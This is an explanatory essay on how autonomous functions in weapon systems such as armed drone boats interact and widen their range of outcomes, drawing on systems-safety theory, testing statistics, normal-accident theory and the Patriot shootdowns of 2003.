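# How Autonomous Functions Interact in a Weapons System and Widen Its Range of Outcomes

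## Autonomous functions and what it means for them to interact

A weapon system has an autonomous function when it performs a task, such as steering round an obstacle or recognising a tank, without a person directing each step. Many modern weapons have several such functions. A drone boat may plan its own route, avoid other vessels, sort the contacts on its radar, aim a gun and turn for home when its radio link fails. Engineers often develop and test these functions one at a time. On the finished boat, the functions run together and affect one another, so the boat may do things that did not appear in any of the separate tests. Engineers have known about this problem for decades, first in telephone networks and later in cars. In weapons, it also concerns the commanders who deploy them and the governments that have debated rules for autonomous weapons since 2013.

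Public debate usually calls a whole weapon "autonomous", as does the US Department of Defense, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that the label fits individual functions better. A person may closely control one task and leave another to the machine, and this division can change during a mission. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), pointed out that a weapon can select its own targets without having any autonomy in flight or navigation.

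Singapore's navy has the opposite arrangement. Since January 2025, its armed patrol vessels have steered themselves through a strait with more than a thousand ships a day, while people remotely operate equipment such as the audio warnings (Singapore Ministry of Defence, *The Republic of Singapore Navy's Unmanned Surface Vessels Progressively Operationalised*). Pioneer, the Singapore armed forces' magazine, described in 2021 how one operator plans the patrol and another controls the weapons.

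Builders can also add autonomy to a platform that never had it. *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) describes a trial in which BAE Systems put its control system on a 14-metre intercept craft not designed for autonomous operation. The boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat and chased it. In another scenario, it fired on a target about a kilometre away after a person authorised the shot.

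Adding an autonomous function can alter others that the engineers have not touched. In *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) noted that older automatic defences stay in one place, so the user knows roughly where they will apply force. If the same targeting software is installed on a platform that roams, the user can no longer say where or when it will attack.

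### Five kinds of function

Boulanin and Verbruggen sorted the autonomous functions of 381 military systems, armed and unarmed, into five kinds. They found that 277 systems had some autonomy in mobility, 154 in targeting, 56 in intelligence, 55 in interoperability and 42 in health management. These counts stop at April 2017 and are out of date, but they give a rough idea of how common each kind is relative to the others. The health-management figure is probably too low, since sales brochures seldom mention such features.

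Mobility covers all the functions that let a system direct its own movement. Many drones only follow coordinates that a person has entered. The MQ-4C Triton, a US surveillance aircraft, can plan its own route, but a person sets the speed, altitude and mission objective it must work within.

Targeting includes finding and tracking targets, ranking them and, in some weapons, attacking them. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, fires on a radar contact only if the contact is approaching, is on a path to hit the ship and is moving within a set range of speeds.

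Intelligence functions collect and interpret information that may never lead to an attack. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where an incoming missile will land, and it can recommend holding fire if nothing of value lies there.

Interoperability means working with other machines or with troops. In a 2016 US Navy exercise, thirteen boats together identified, surrounded and harassed a vessel playing the enemy while one person supervised them all.

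Health management is how a system looks after its own condition, including its power, fuel and faults. A recent example is the USX-1 Defiant, a 180-foot demonstration ship meant to spend up to a year at sea with nobody aboard. *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running account by the US military's research agency, DARPA, records that the ship completed a refuelling at sea in September 2025, using water in place of fuel and with no one on its deck.

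The boundaries between these kinds of function are loose. A drone that detects the loss of its data link is managing its health. If it flies home in response, the health function has changed what the mobility function does.

### Interaction, outcome and emergent behaviour

An interaction is a case in which the effect of one function depends on what another function is doing. Most interactions are deliberate. A route planner, for example, must influence the rudder to be useful. The troublesome interactions are those that nobody looked for. Telephone engineers met them early, such as when a subscriber blocked a number and call forwarding still sent a call to it, though both services worked as designed. *Feature Interaction in Pervasive Computing Systems* describes services that each perform correctly but combine into unexpected, possibly adverse behaviour. Juarez-Dominguez, Day and Joyce (2008),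 in *Modelling Feature Interactions in the Automotive Domain*, frame the test as whether a feature performs the same among other features as it does alone.

An outcome is what the whole system ends up doing in a given situation, described at the level that matters to its users and to those it may harm. For example, "the boat ran down a dinghy" is an outcome, but "the rudder moved twelve degrees" is too detailed to count as one. Outcome variety is the number of different outcomes a system can produce, weighted where possible by how likely each is. With weighting, a boat that returns safely 999 times in 1,000 and runs aground once has far less variety than a boat that does each half the time, although both have two outcomes.

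Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that examining its parts separately does not reveal. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method, lists the conditions under which separate examination is enough. The parts must work independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, and be free of feedback loops, and analysts must be able to study their interactions in pairs and add up the results. An aircraft's weight meets these conditions because it is the sum of the weights of its parts, but safety often does not. In one of the handbook's examples, a US Navy pilot in a planned test aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile when the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software launched a live missile from a better position,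 even though nothing on the aircraft had failed.

### Four ways in which functions affect each other

Autonomous functions interact most simply when one feeds data to another. For example, a classifier labels a radar contact and the weapon control acts on the label. A wrong label affects what the weapon control does, and so does a correct label used for a purpose its supplier did not intend. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025), a policy note on how capabilities interact to widen a system's range of outcomes, compares the effect to dominoes.

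Two functions may also command the same actuator, the device that turns a signal into movement, such as a rudder or a throttle. Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues showed that such commands can conflict even when they are sent at different times. For example, one feature of a car may command full throttle, and another may command very little while the throttle is still opening. They also included conflicts between actuators that affect the same quantity, such as the brake and throttle, which both affect speed. A car has perhaps ten to twenty actuators, few enough for a specialist to list the pairs that can conflict.

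Sharing a resource is easier to overlook, because the functions may have nothing in common except the processor, battery, camera or radio channel they use. In Leveson and Thomas's account of the Mars Polar Lander, engineers started the landing software early to even out the load on the processor. The software was therefore already running when the landing legs unfolded and produced false touchdown signals, and it shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface.

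Finally, one function can change the surroundings that another senses. Rental cars once brought Washington state's ferry service to a halt because their anti-theft devices disabled any car that moved with its engine off, and a ferry moves every car on its deck. This kind of interaction has no cable or message to trace. *SHACR (2026)*, a paper on smart homes, describes how two automation rules with no direct link can still combine into a hazard through a chain of physical effects, which no one can see by reading either rule alone.

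Other schemes divide interactions differently. Gill's *Safety-Feature Modeling and Adaptive Resource Management for Mixed-Criticality Cyber-Physical Systems*, a US research project, named three channels: software, physical dynamics and shared computing resources. The fourfold division is practical because engineers can look for three of the four kinds in separate documents. Data feeds appear in the software design, conflicting commands in the list of actuators, and shared resources in the power and processor budgets. Effects through the surroundings appear in none of these.

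### A patrol boat meets a trawler

An imagined armed patrol boat makes the definitions easier to apply. The example is plausible given BAE's trial and the first live-fire training exercise of the US Navy's own drone boat, the GARC, which the Navy confirmed in July 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). The imagined boat guards the approaches to a harbour. It has one gun, one onboard computer, one operator ashore and five autonomous functions.

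| Function | What it uses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Route planning | Chart, patrol area, current destination | Picks the shortest safe course and steers along it |
| Collision avoidance | Radar, camera | Overrides the steering when another vessel looks likely to come too close |
| Contact classification | Radar tracks, camera images | Labels each vessel as merchant, fishing, pleasure craft or possible attacker |
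| Engagement control | Labels from contact classification | Trains the gun on a possible attacker; fires only if the operator authorises it |
| Return on lost link | Radio signal from shore | After 30 seconds of silence, makes the harbour the destination and sets a speed of six knots |

The boat is heading out to sea at ten knots when a trawler approaches head on. At a range of one kilometre, the collision-avoidance function turns the boat to starboard, as the rules of the sea require. The turn takes the boat behind a headland, which blocks its radio link. Thirty seconds later, the return-on-lost-link function sets the harbour as the new destination. The route-planning function then selects the shortest deep-water course, which follows an inshore channel under the cliffs. The operator normally keeps the boat farther out because the radio does not reach into that channel, but the planner compares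 routes by distance and depth and has no data on radio coverage.

The trawler needs the same channel. It travels at eight knots and the boat at six, so it is soon astern and gaining about 60 metres a minute. Collision avoidance moves the boat aside whenever the trawler comes close, and route planning returns it to its planned route once the gap opens again. The trawler's skipper cannot tell which way the boat will go next, so the skipper gives up on overtaking and slows down to follow.

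Nearer the harbour, the water is full of ferries and yachts. Collision avoidance has priority on the computer and now uses nearly all of its capacity. Contact classification therefore stops using camera images, as its designers specified for this situation, and relies on radar tracks alone. The tracks don't show the trawler's nets, only that a vessel closed from astern, matched the boat's speed and followed it round two bends. This matches the pattern the designers supplied for an attacker stalking its target. Contact classification changes the trawler's label from "fishing" to "possible attacker", and engagement control trains the gun on its wheelhouse.

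An armed boat leads a fishing crew towards a crowded harbour at gunpoint, and its operator can neither see this nor stop it. The boat does not fire, because no authorisation can reach it. If the navy had also given it a self-defence mode that fires without waiting for a person, the same sequence of events could end in deaths. Some ship defences have such a mode for attacks that are too fast for people to react to.

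All four kinds of interaction occurred: a destination and a label passed from one function to the next, two functions sent conflicting commands to the rudder, two competed for the computer's resources, and the boat's weaving changed the trawler's behaviour, which contact classification then measured. Each function would pass its own test on the evidence of that afternoon. The boat was reliable throughout in the ICRC's sense, which concerns how often a system fails. The ICRC distinguishes this from predictability, which concerns how a system will perform in a particular circumstance.

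One more rule, keeping the gun stowed whenever the link is down, would have prevented all this. The boat would lose little except the threat of a pointed gun, since it cannot fire without the operator's authorisation. But the need for the rule would not be obvious to an engineer who had not already heard about the trawler.

### Broken parts, mistakes and attacks

An interaction can occur even when every part meets its specification, every person follows the procedure, and no one deliberately interferes with the system. It therefore differs from a broken part, which can be fixed by replacing it, from an operator's error, and from a hostile act such as jamming a radio or spoofing a sensor (feeding it false signals).

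Real events are seldom so easy to categorize. A headland blocked the patrol boat's radio, but a blown fuse, an operator on the wrong frequency, or a smuggler with a jammer would also have cut off contact. Any of these could have started the same sequence, and the interactions would have led to the same outcome.

Leveson and Thomas give cases of each mixture. When lithium-ion batteries malfunctioned on airliners in 2013, one malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the valves meant to clear the smoke. Pilot error was part of a 2012 accident in Moscow, in which a Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches sensing weight on the wheels did not trip, and the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

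Reuters reported in August 2025 that a US Navy test drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. An unnamed person with direct knowledge attributed this accident and a later collision to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the builders declined to comment.

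Hostile acts also mix with interactions because an opponent can deliberately search for interactions. Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh (2008), in *Feature interaction*, warned that interactions between features can create security holes for attackers to exploit. Someone who knew the patrol boat's rules could make it leave its post by running a jammer for half a minute.

### From component tests to fielding

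Test and evaluation means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging the data against stated criteria. Programmes differ in detail, but testing usually progresses from single components to the whole system. Engineers first test each component or function alone, for instance by running the classifier on stored images. In integration tests, they join the functions and check that data and commands pass between them correctly. In system tests, they run the whole boat through missions, first in simulation and then at sea. The customer then checks the product against the requirements in acceptance trials. After these trials, the system is fielded, which means it is put into operational use.

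The Defiant followed roughly this path. Its builders finished construction in February 2025 and tested the component systems and their integration in Puget Sound. In September the ship sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles down the Pacific coast in five days. Engineers made changes over the winter, and by late March 2026 the new perception, navigation and machinery-control software was in its final acceptance trials. Changing software this late can make earlier results for the combined system out of date, even if the other functions stay the same.

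Singapore's vessels were in sea trials by March 2021 and began operational patrols almost four years later. Singapore's Ministry of Defence reports that their collision-avoidance software completed over 12 million kilometres in simulation without a collision, which it equates to 26 years of real-world testing, and that the vessels logged more than 1,000 hours of autonomous operation at sea without needing a person to intervene. This is a strong record for navigation, but it is little evidence of how navigation would work alongside autonomous weapon control. Singapore has so far avoided that question by leaving the weapons to people. BAE's trial came closer to combining the two, but in Bahtic's account the chase and the shooting were separate scenarios. The direct hits at a kilometre therefore do not show what the boat would do if a ferry crossed its bow during a chase while the gun was active.

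## Theory: why combining functions can multiply outcomes

BAE's testers could settle that doubt with one more scenario, but many similar doubts would remain. Each function on a boat can run alongside every mode of every other function, so the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of functions.

### Counting the combinations

A mode is one of the distinct states in which a function can operate. Suppose each of the imagined patrol boat's five functions has four modes: off, standby, active and degraded, which means running with part of its data missing, as contact classification did once it stopped using the camera. Any mode of one function can occur with any mode of the others, so the boat has 4⁵ = 1,024 joint modes. If engineers start with everything on standby and put one function at a time through its other three modes, they see 16 of these 1,024 joint modes.

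The five functions form 10 pairs and 10 triples. Each pair has 16 combinations of modes, which makes 160 for all the pairs, few enough for an engineer to read through in an afternoon. A sixth function with four modes would raise the number of pairs to only 15 but the number of joint modes to 4,096. Some test designs, such as covering arrays, therefore cover every pair or triple rather than every joint mode. The office of the US Air Force's chief scientist wrote in 2015 that autonomy software has "simply too many possible states and combination of states" to test each one (quoted in Scharre 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank).

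Different joint modes can, however, lead to the same outcome. When engagement control is off, the gun stays still whatever contact classification is doing, so the 256 joint modes with engagement control off reduce to 64 that could differ in ways that matter. On an empty sea, most of those 64 end the same way, with the boat finishing its patrol and going home.

One joint mode can also lead to several outcomes, depending on the boat's surroundings and on what happened earlier. With the link lost and classification degraded, the boat would be harmless in an empty bay, but in a busy channel it pointed a gun at a trawler's crew. In a real case that Scharre describes, eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment lost their onboard computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line. The line's location was well known, but no test had revealed how crossing it would affect the software.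 The figure of 1,024 is therefore the number of joint modes in which a surprise might occur, not an estimate of how many surprises there are.

### Outcome variety as a number

Measuring outcome variety requires the probability of each outcome. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, from information theory:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of an outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and H is the average surprise. The quantity 2^H is easier to picture, as an effective number of outcomes. For example, four equally likely outcomes give H = 2 and 2^H = 4. If one of the four is much more likely than the rest, 2^H falls towards 1. Ecologists use the same quantity to measure species diversity. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) describes it as the number of equally common types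 that would give the same diversity.

The table shows an invented case in which the navy first switches on only the patrol boat's navigation function and then switches on all five functions.

| Outcome of a patrol | Navigation only | All five functions |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on schedule | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Returns late | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Blocks another vessel's path | – | 0.03 |
| Needs a tow | – | 0.02 |
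| Trains its gun on a harmless vessel | – | 0.01 |
| Entropy H, in bits | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Effective outcomes, 2^H | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The plain count of outcomes rises from two to five, but the effective number rises only from 1.1 to 1.6 because the new outcomes are rare. Both measures belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives the general formula, (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)), where the order q sets how much weight rare types get. An order of 0 gives the plain count, and the formula approaches the effective number, 2^H, as q approaches 1. At order 2, where common outcomes dominate, the boat's Hill number rises from 1.04 to 1.23. An analyst who worries about rare outcomes should therefore report the plain count as well.

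The most serious omission is that the score does not measure how severe the outcomes are. If the last outcome in the table were "fires on a harmless vessel", the score would still be 1.6. A boat that sank a ferry on 98% of its patrols and came home on the other 2% would score 1.1, the same as the boat that is occasionally late. A rare disaster also hardly changes the score. Adding a 1 in 10,000 chance of ramming a ferry raises the navigation-only boat's score from 1.103 to 1.104.

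*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), a paper on diversity measures for machine learning, identifies two more weaknesses of Hill numbers, which assume that the probabilities are known and ignore how similar the types are. The first weakness is worse for weapons than for wildlife, because nobody has good estimates of the probabilities before fielding, and an outcome that nobody has imagined gets no estimate at all. The second lets an analyst raise the score just by splitting "returns late" into "an hour late" and "two hours late". Hill numbers are useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same missions with the same list of outcomes, as long as the analyst reports severity separately.

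Entropy also shows that some multiplication is harmless. When two functions are independent, their entropies add and their effective numbers of results multiply. Five independent functions with 1.1 effective results each together have about 1.6. Testers can handle this growth because they can calculate the probability of any combination by multiplying the probabilities found in separate tests, which they can't do when the functions interact.

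### The interaction term

Statisticians represent an interaction between two functions as a product:

y = b₀ + b₁a + b₂b + b₁₂ab

Here a and b are each 0 when their function is off and 1 when it is on, and y is something testers can measure, such as how many times an hour the boat changes course. Suppose it changes course once an hour with both functions off, three times with only return on lost link running, and five times with only collision avoidance running. Then b₀ = 1, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 4. If the functions did not interact, running both would give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 course changes an hour. If the boat instead changes course 40 times an hour, as it might with a trawler behind it, the remaining 33 is b₁₂.

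Tests that vary one function at a time cannot estimate b₁₂. In each of the first three runs, a or b is zero, so the product ab is zero and b₁₂ drops out of the equation. Repeating those runs or using better instruments would make the estimates of the other three coefficients more precise, but estimating b₁₂ requires a run with both functions on.

With five functions that are each either on or off, the full equation has 32 coefficients. One is the constant, five belong to single functions, and 26 belong to groups of two or more. Testing the functions one at a time takes six runs, which determine only the constant and the five single-function coefficients. Most of the other 26 may be close to zero in a real boat, but single-function tests can't show whether they are. The incident with the trawler depended on the term for all five functions together, since the gun would not have pointed at the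 wheelhouse if any one of them had been off.

The size of the interaction term also depends on the scale of measurement. If one function doubles the number of course changes, another triples it, and running both multiplies it by six, the equation above gives an interaction. The interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Analysts should therefore choose the scale that matters to the people affected before they see the data.

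### What it would cost to test everything

A simulator could run all 1,024 joint modes in a day or so, but one run of each would give little information about rare failures. Suppose a failure has probability p in every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. This rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

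Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from "zero events" that a drug does not cause the harm. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

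Showing that a failure rate is under 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing it separately for each of 1,024 joint modes takes about 3 million trials, or 350 years for one boat at an hour per trial. Singapore's patrol vessels logged 1,000 hours without human intervention. If each hour counts as an independent trial, that record is still compatible with needing intervention about once every two weeks of continuous running.

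Testers can put an upper limit on the overall failure rate without a separate guarantee for every joint mode. If the trial missions are a random sample of real ones, 3,000 missions without a failure are enough to set such a limit, whatever modes the boat passes through. This requires far fewer missions than testing each joint mode separately. But a combination that arises in one mission in 10,000 has about a three in four chance of never appearing in those 3,000. The sample also has to resemble future use, and an enemy with a jammer can make a rare combination common.

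The same arithmetic applies after a system is fielded. If it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on each mission, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in its first 1,000 missions and a 95% chance in its first 3,000, so its owners should expect a failure even though one is unlikely on any one mission.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory around accidents of this kind after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that failure is inevitable in some systems, however many warnings and safeguards engineers build in. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

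In Perrow's theory, a system belongs to this class when it has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned and unexpected interactions between components, which set off sequences that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, so people usually have time to sort them out. An assembly line is tightly coupled, but when it stops, the staff can generally see why.

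Three Mile Island had both properties. In Scharre's account, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve on their line closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. A relief valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. In a control room with some 2,000 alarms, the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck relief valve.

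Van Bossuyt, O'Halloran and Arlitt (2019) report in *A method of identifying and analyzing irrational system behavior* that engineers have largely found and corrected the failures that come from a single part, so the remaining failures often come from several events combining in a way nobody predicted. The paper mentions a metro collision in Singapore that injured 38 people after a series of unexpected interactions in the signalling.

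The theory is hard to test, because its supporters and critics disagree about which accidents belong to it. Scharre discusses the Fukushima meltdown of 2011 as a normal accident, since one earthquake cut the grid power and sent a wave over the walls that protected the backup generators. Perrow (2012) rejected that reading in *Getting to Catastrophe*, writing that everyone tries hard to be safe in a normal accident, whereas Fukushima's operator had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Perrow excluded Bhopal and Chernobyl on similar grounds, although Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) had said in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that both met Perrow's criteria. The claim that accidents are inevitable is also compatible with almost any safety record if the period is long enough.

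*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably requires anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI system to explain the relevant interactions. Without that explanation, the theory gives a reason to look for trouble but no estimate of how much there is.

### Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons

Scharre applied Perrow's theory to weapons that choose their own targets. A complex weapon may be predictable under most conditions, but its users cannot be sure where those conditions end. Automation can also tighten coupling. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) explains that a loosely coupled system has slack, meaning the time, visibility and opportunity that people need to intervene. The patrol boat's encounter with the trawler was slow enough for a person to act, but the operator could not see it or intervene.

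Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do after it starts to go wrong and before a person can correct it. This depends on what the weapon does and where, how fast it acts, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. To show the effect of autonomy alone, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars and imagines that they all share a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

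| Weapon | What the fault could do |
|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | It flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit one wrong target; the operator then stops firing |
| Harpy, a munition that searches for radars itself | It searches a wide area for over two and a half hours and can hit one wrong target; recalling others already in the air may be impossible |
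| Imagined drone that asks a person to approve each target | One missile may go astray before the operator halts the attacks |
| Imagined drone that needs no approval | It may stay up for 8 to 24 hours and attack wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

Damage potential measures part of what entropy does not. Scharre also added up damage potential across a whole fleet, because identical weapons have identical flaws. Thousands of copies of one program could all make the same mistake on the same day, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. Scharre's main military example is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

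The comparison is persuasive about consequences, though part of its conclusion follows from the definition, since a failing weapon will naturally do more harm if nobody can correct it. How much protection human approval gives is less certain. Scharre acknowledged that an operator may not notice a failure until after it has happened, and that handing an inattentive person the wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed gives "merely the illusion of control". On the patrol boat, the need for authorisation would have prevented a shot, but it did not stop the gun from being pointed.

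### The high-reliability reply

Rochlin and colleagues knew Perrow's argument and looked for organisations that seemed to contradict it, spending time aboard two US aircraft carriers. The crews were young, half the officers left each year, and nearly the whole crew changed about every forty months. Yet when the USS Enterprise recorded its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987, it had no recorded case of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop aircraft on the deck. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such losses is about 1 in 83,000 landings.

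The researchers credited the record to overlapping checks and constant training. As many as a dozen people listened in while the gear was set, and crew members repeated the settings in two places. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could stop flight operations without asking anyone, and faced no penalty for being wrong. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the researchers saw the risks rise.

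*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) concludes from this research that nobody should deploy AI in high-risk work where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. Its example is face recognition, which police used at 15 public events in South Wales to catch 234 wanted people, but which also produced 2,451 false alarms. Staff with time to spare could check every alarm, but an officer wearing a body camera could not do so while facing someone believed to be armed.

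Dulac and colleagues replied that the studies of carriers and air traffic control support Perrow, because these systems are safe only in lacking the properties he warned about. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits and carefully controls handovers between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. In peacetime, a carrier can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere.

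*Organizing for Reliability* also points out that the researchers studied subunits, such as flight operations, that did not necessarily represent the whole organisation. The Enterprise, for example, had a spotless landing record but had also run onto a rock off San Diego.

For a weapon with several autonomous functions, these practices would help most before and after a mission, for instance in deciding which functions to switch on and in reporting near misses. They would help less during the mission because the functions exchange commands many times a second, too fast for people to follow the way a dozen people can listen in on a landing.

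### Safeguards that add complexity

Perrow objected to extra safeguards because each one is another part and can interact like any other. Dulac and colleagues repeat the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) concluded that safety measures added afterwards cause a disproportionate share of accidents, and that designers should build safety in from the start.

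People also change their behaviour when they know there is a backup. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, the political scientist Scott Sagan recalled that a B-52 carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the United States in 2007. Several people could have checked what the missiles were, but each assumed someone else would.

Sagan had similarly argued that more guards at nuclear plants could mean less security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated the three mechanisms Sagan proposed: one fault that defeats all the guards at once, guards who leave the work to one another, and managers who take more risks because they feel protected. The results supported two of the three. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that arguments like Sagan's are only a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, not proof that an extra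 guard brings no benefit. The same holds for weapons. Adding a run-time monitor with four modes to the patrol boat quadruples its joint modes to 4,096, but that alone does not make the boat more dangerous.

Dulac and colleagues also thought Perrow was too pessimistic because he treated redundancy, the duplication of parts or checks, as the only engineering remedy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, separate its parts or fit interlocks, which prevent certain combinations from arising. For example, an interlock could keep the gun stowed whenever the link is down. Requiring engagement control to be off whenever return on lost link is active would eliminate 192 of the boat's 1,024 joint modes.

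The effect of separating a system's parts is harder to judge. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), decentralising a system loosens the coupling but makes it more complex, while centralising does the reverse. Perrow, in the 2012 essay, held that modular systems reduce both coupling and complexity. The effect probably depends on the links between the modules. Five functions on five separate computers no longer have to share a processor, but they need more messages to stay synchronised, and each message can arrive late.

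### When another function narrows the outcomes

An added function narrows the range of outcomes when it makes many situations end in the same result. In the invented case above, the boat with all five functions had 1.6 effective outcomes. Suppose the builders add a monitor that stops the boat and stows the gun at the first departure from plan. The four unwanted outcomes, with a combined probability of 0.10, become a single outcome in which the boat stops and waits for help. The effective number falls to 1.4, although the boat now has more functions and more joint modes.

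False alarms can cancel the gain. If the monitor also stops the boat on 10 of every 90 patrols that would have gone well, the probabilities become 0.80 and 0.20, and the effective number rises to about 1.65. Outcomes are then slightly more varied than they were without the monitor, but the boat no longer blocks traffic or threatens fishing crews. Most people would prefer the boat with the monitor, which is another reason to consider severity as well as variety.

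The calculation assumes that the monitor works as intended. The monitor must be able to override every other function's commands to the rudder, throttle and gun, or another function can undo what it does. It should not depend on the same radar or computer as the functions it watches, because one fault could then affect them all. The state it forces on the boat must also be safe wherever the boat is. Stopping in front of a container ship, for example, could cause a collision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies systems safety to AI, describes the underlying approach, in which engineers identify the states that precede a loss, then either redesign the system so that it cannot enter them or add controls that bring it back.

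### Reliable groups of unpredictable parts

Some military writers see emergent behaviour as something to exploit. Daniel Trusilo argued in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* in 2022 that individual drones in a swarm can become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable.

Suppose ten drones search for a raft, and each has an even chance of spotting it, independently of the others. Together they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely combinations of hits and misses, the same number as the patrol boat's joint modes. At least one drone spots the raft in 1,023 of them. Nobody can predict which drones will spot it, but the group misses it only about once in a thousand searches, while a single drone would miss it half the time.

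The result depends on the drones failing independently. If a fault in their shared software blinds all of them on one search in twenty, the group will miss the raft at least that often, however many drones search. Scharre's warning about identical weapons with identical flaws applies here.

In *Forged at the Edge of Chaos* (2022), US Air Force officers Byrnes and Olson proposed a class of "emergent function weapons", in which no single device can perform the weapon's function or has any concept of it in its program. The function appears only when many devices interact, much as four ants in a terrarium wander about while 40 or 400 begin to organise themselves. The officers saw practical advantages in this design, because the devices could run on little power and computing and the information that makes the weapon work would be spread among them.

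Byrnes and Olson also described the main difficulty, which is that roboticists who tried this approach in the 1990s found it hard to tell which behaviour would emerge from a given set of rules. They looked to machine learning and extensive simulation to find useful behaviour, and expected at least as many technical and ethical challenges as opportunities. Even when a simulation turns up a useful behaviour, the same rules may produce harmful behaviour under conditions that the simulation left out.

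Trusilo replied to critics of swarms that both sides can be right, depending on the level at which they assess the system. A commander may care only whether the swarm destroyed a radar, and by that standard its outcomes may hardly vary. People living near the radar care where each drone comes down, which may be different every time.

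## Case reports: accidents and failed trials

Few weapon accidents leave enough public evidence to show how the weapon's functions affected one another. The two best documented happened during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died. Britain and the United States both investigated, and a psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s later wrote about both shootdowns. There is less evidence about more recent accidents with drone boats and a drone aircraft, and one of those accidents probably did not result from an interaction between functions.

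### Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with a crew. When the radar detects an object, software classifies its track (the record of its position and movement) as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

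Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where the radar picture is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an engagement. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, none of which ended in a shootdown, and the Army came to rely on the mode.

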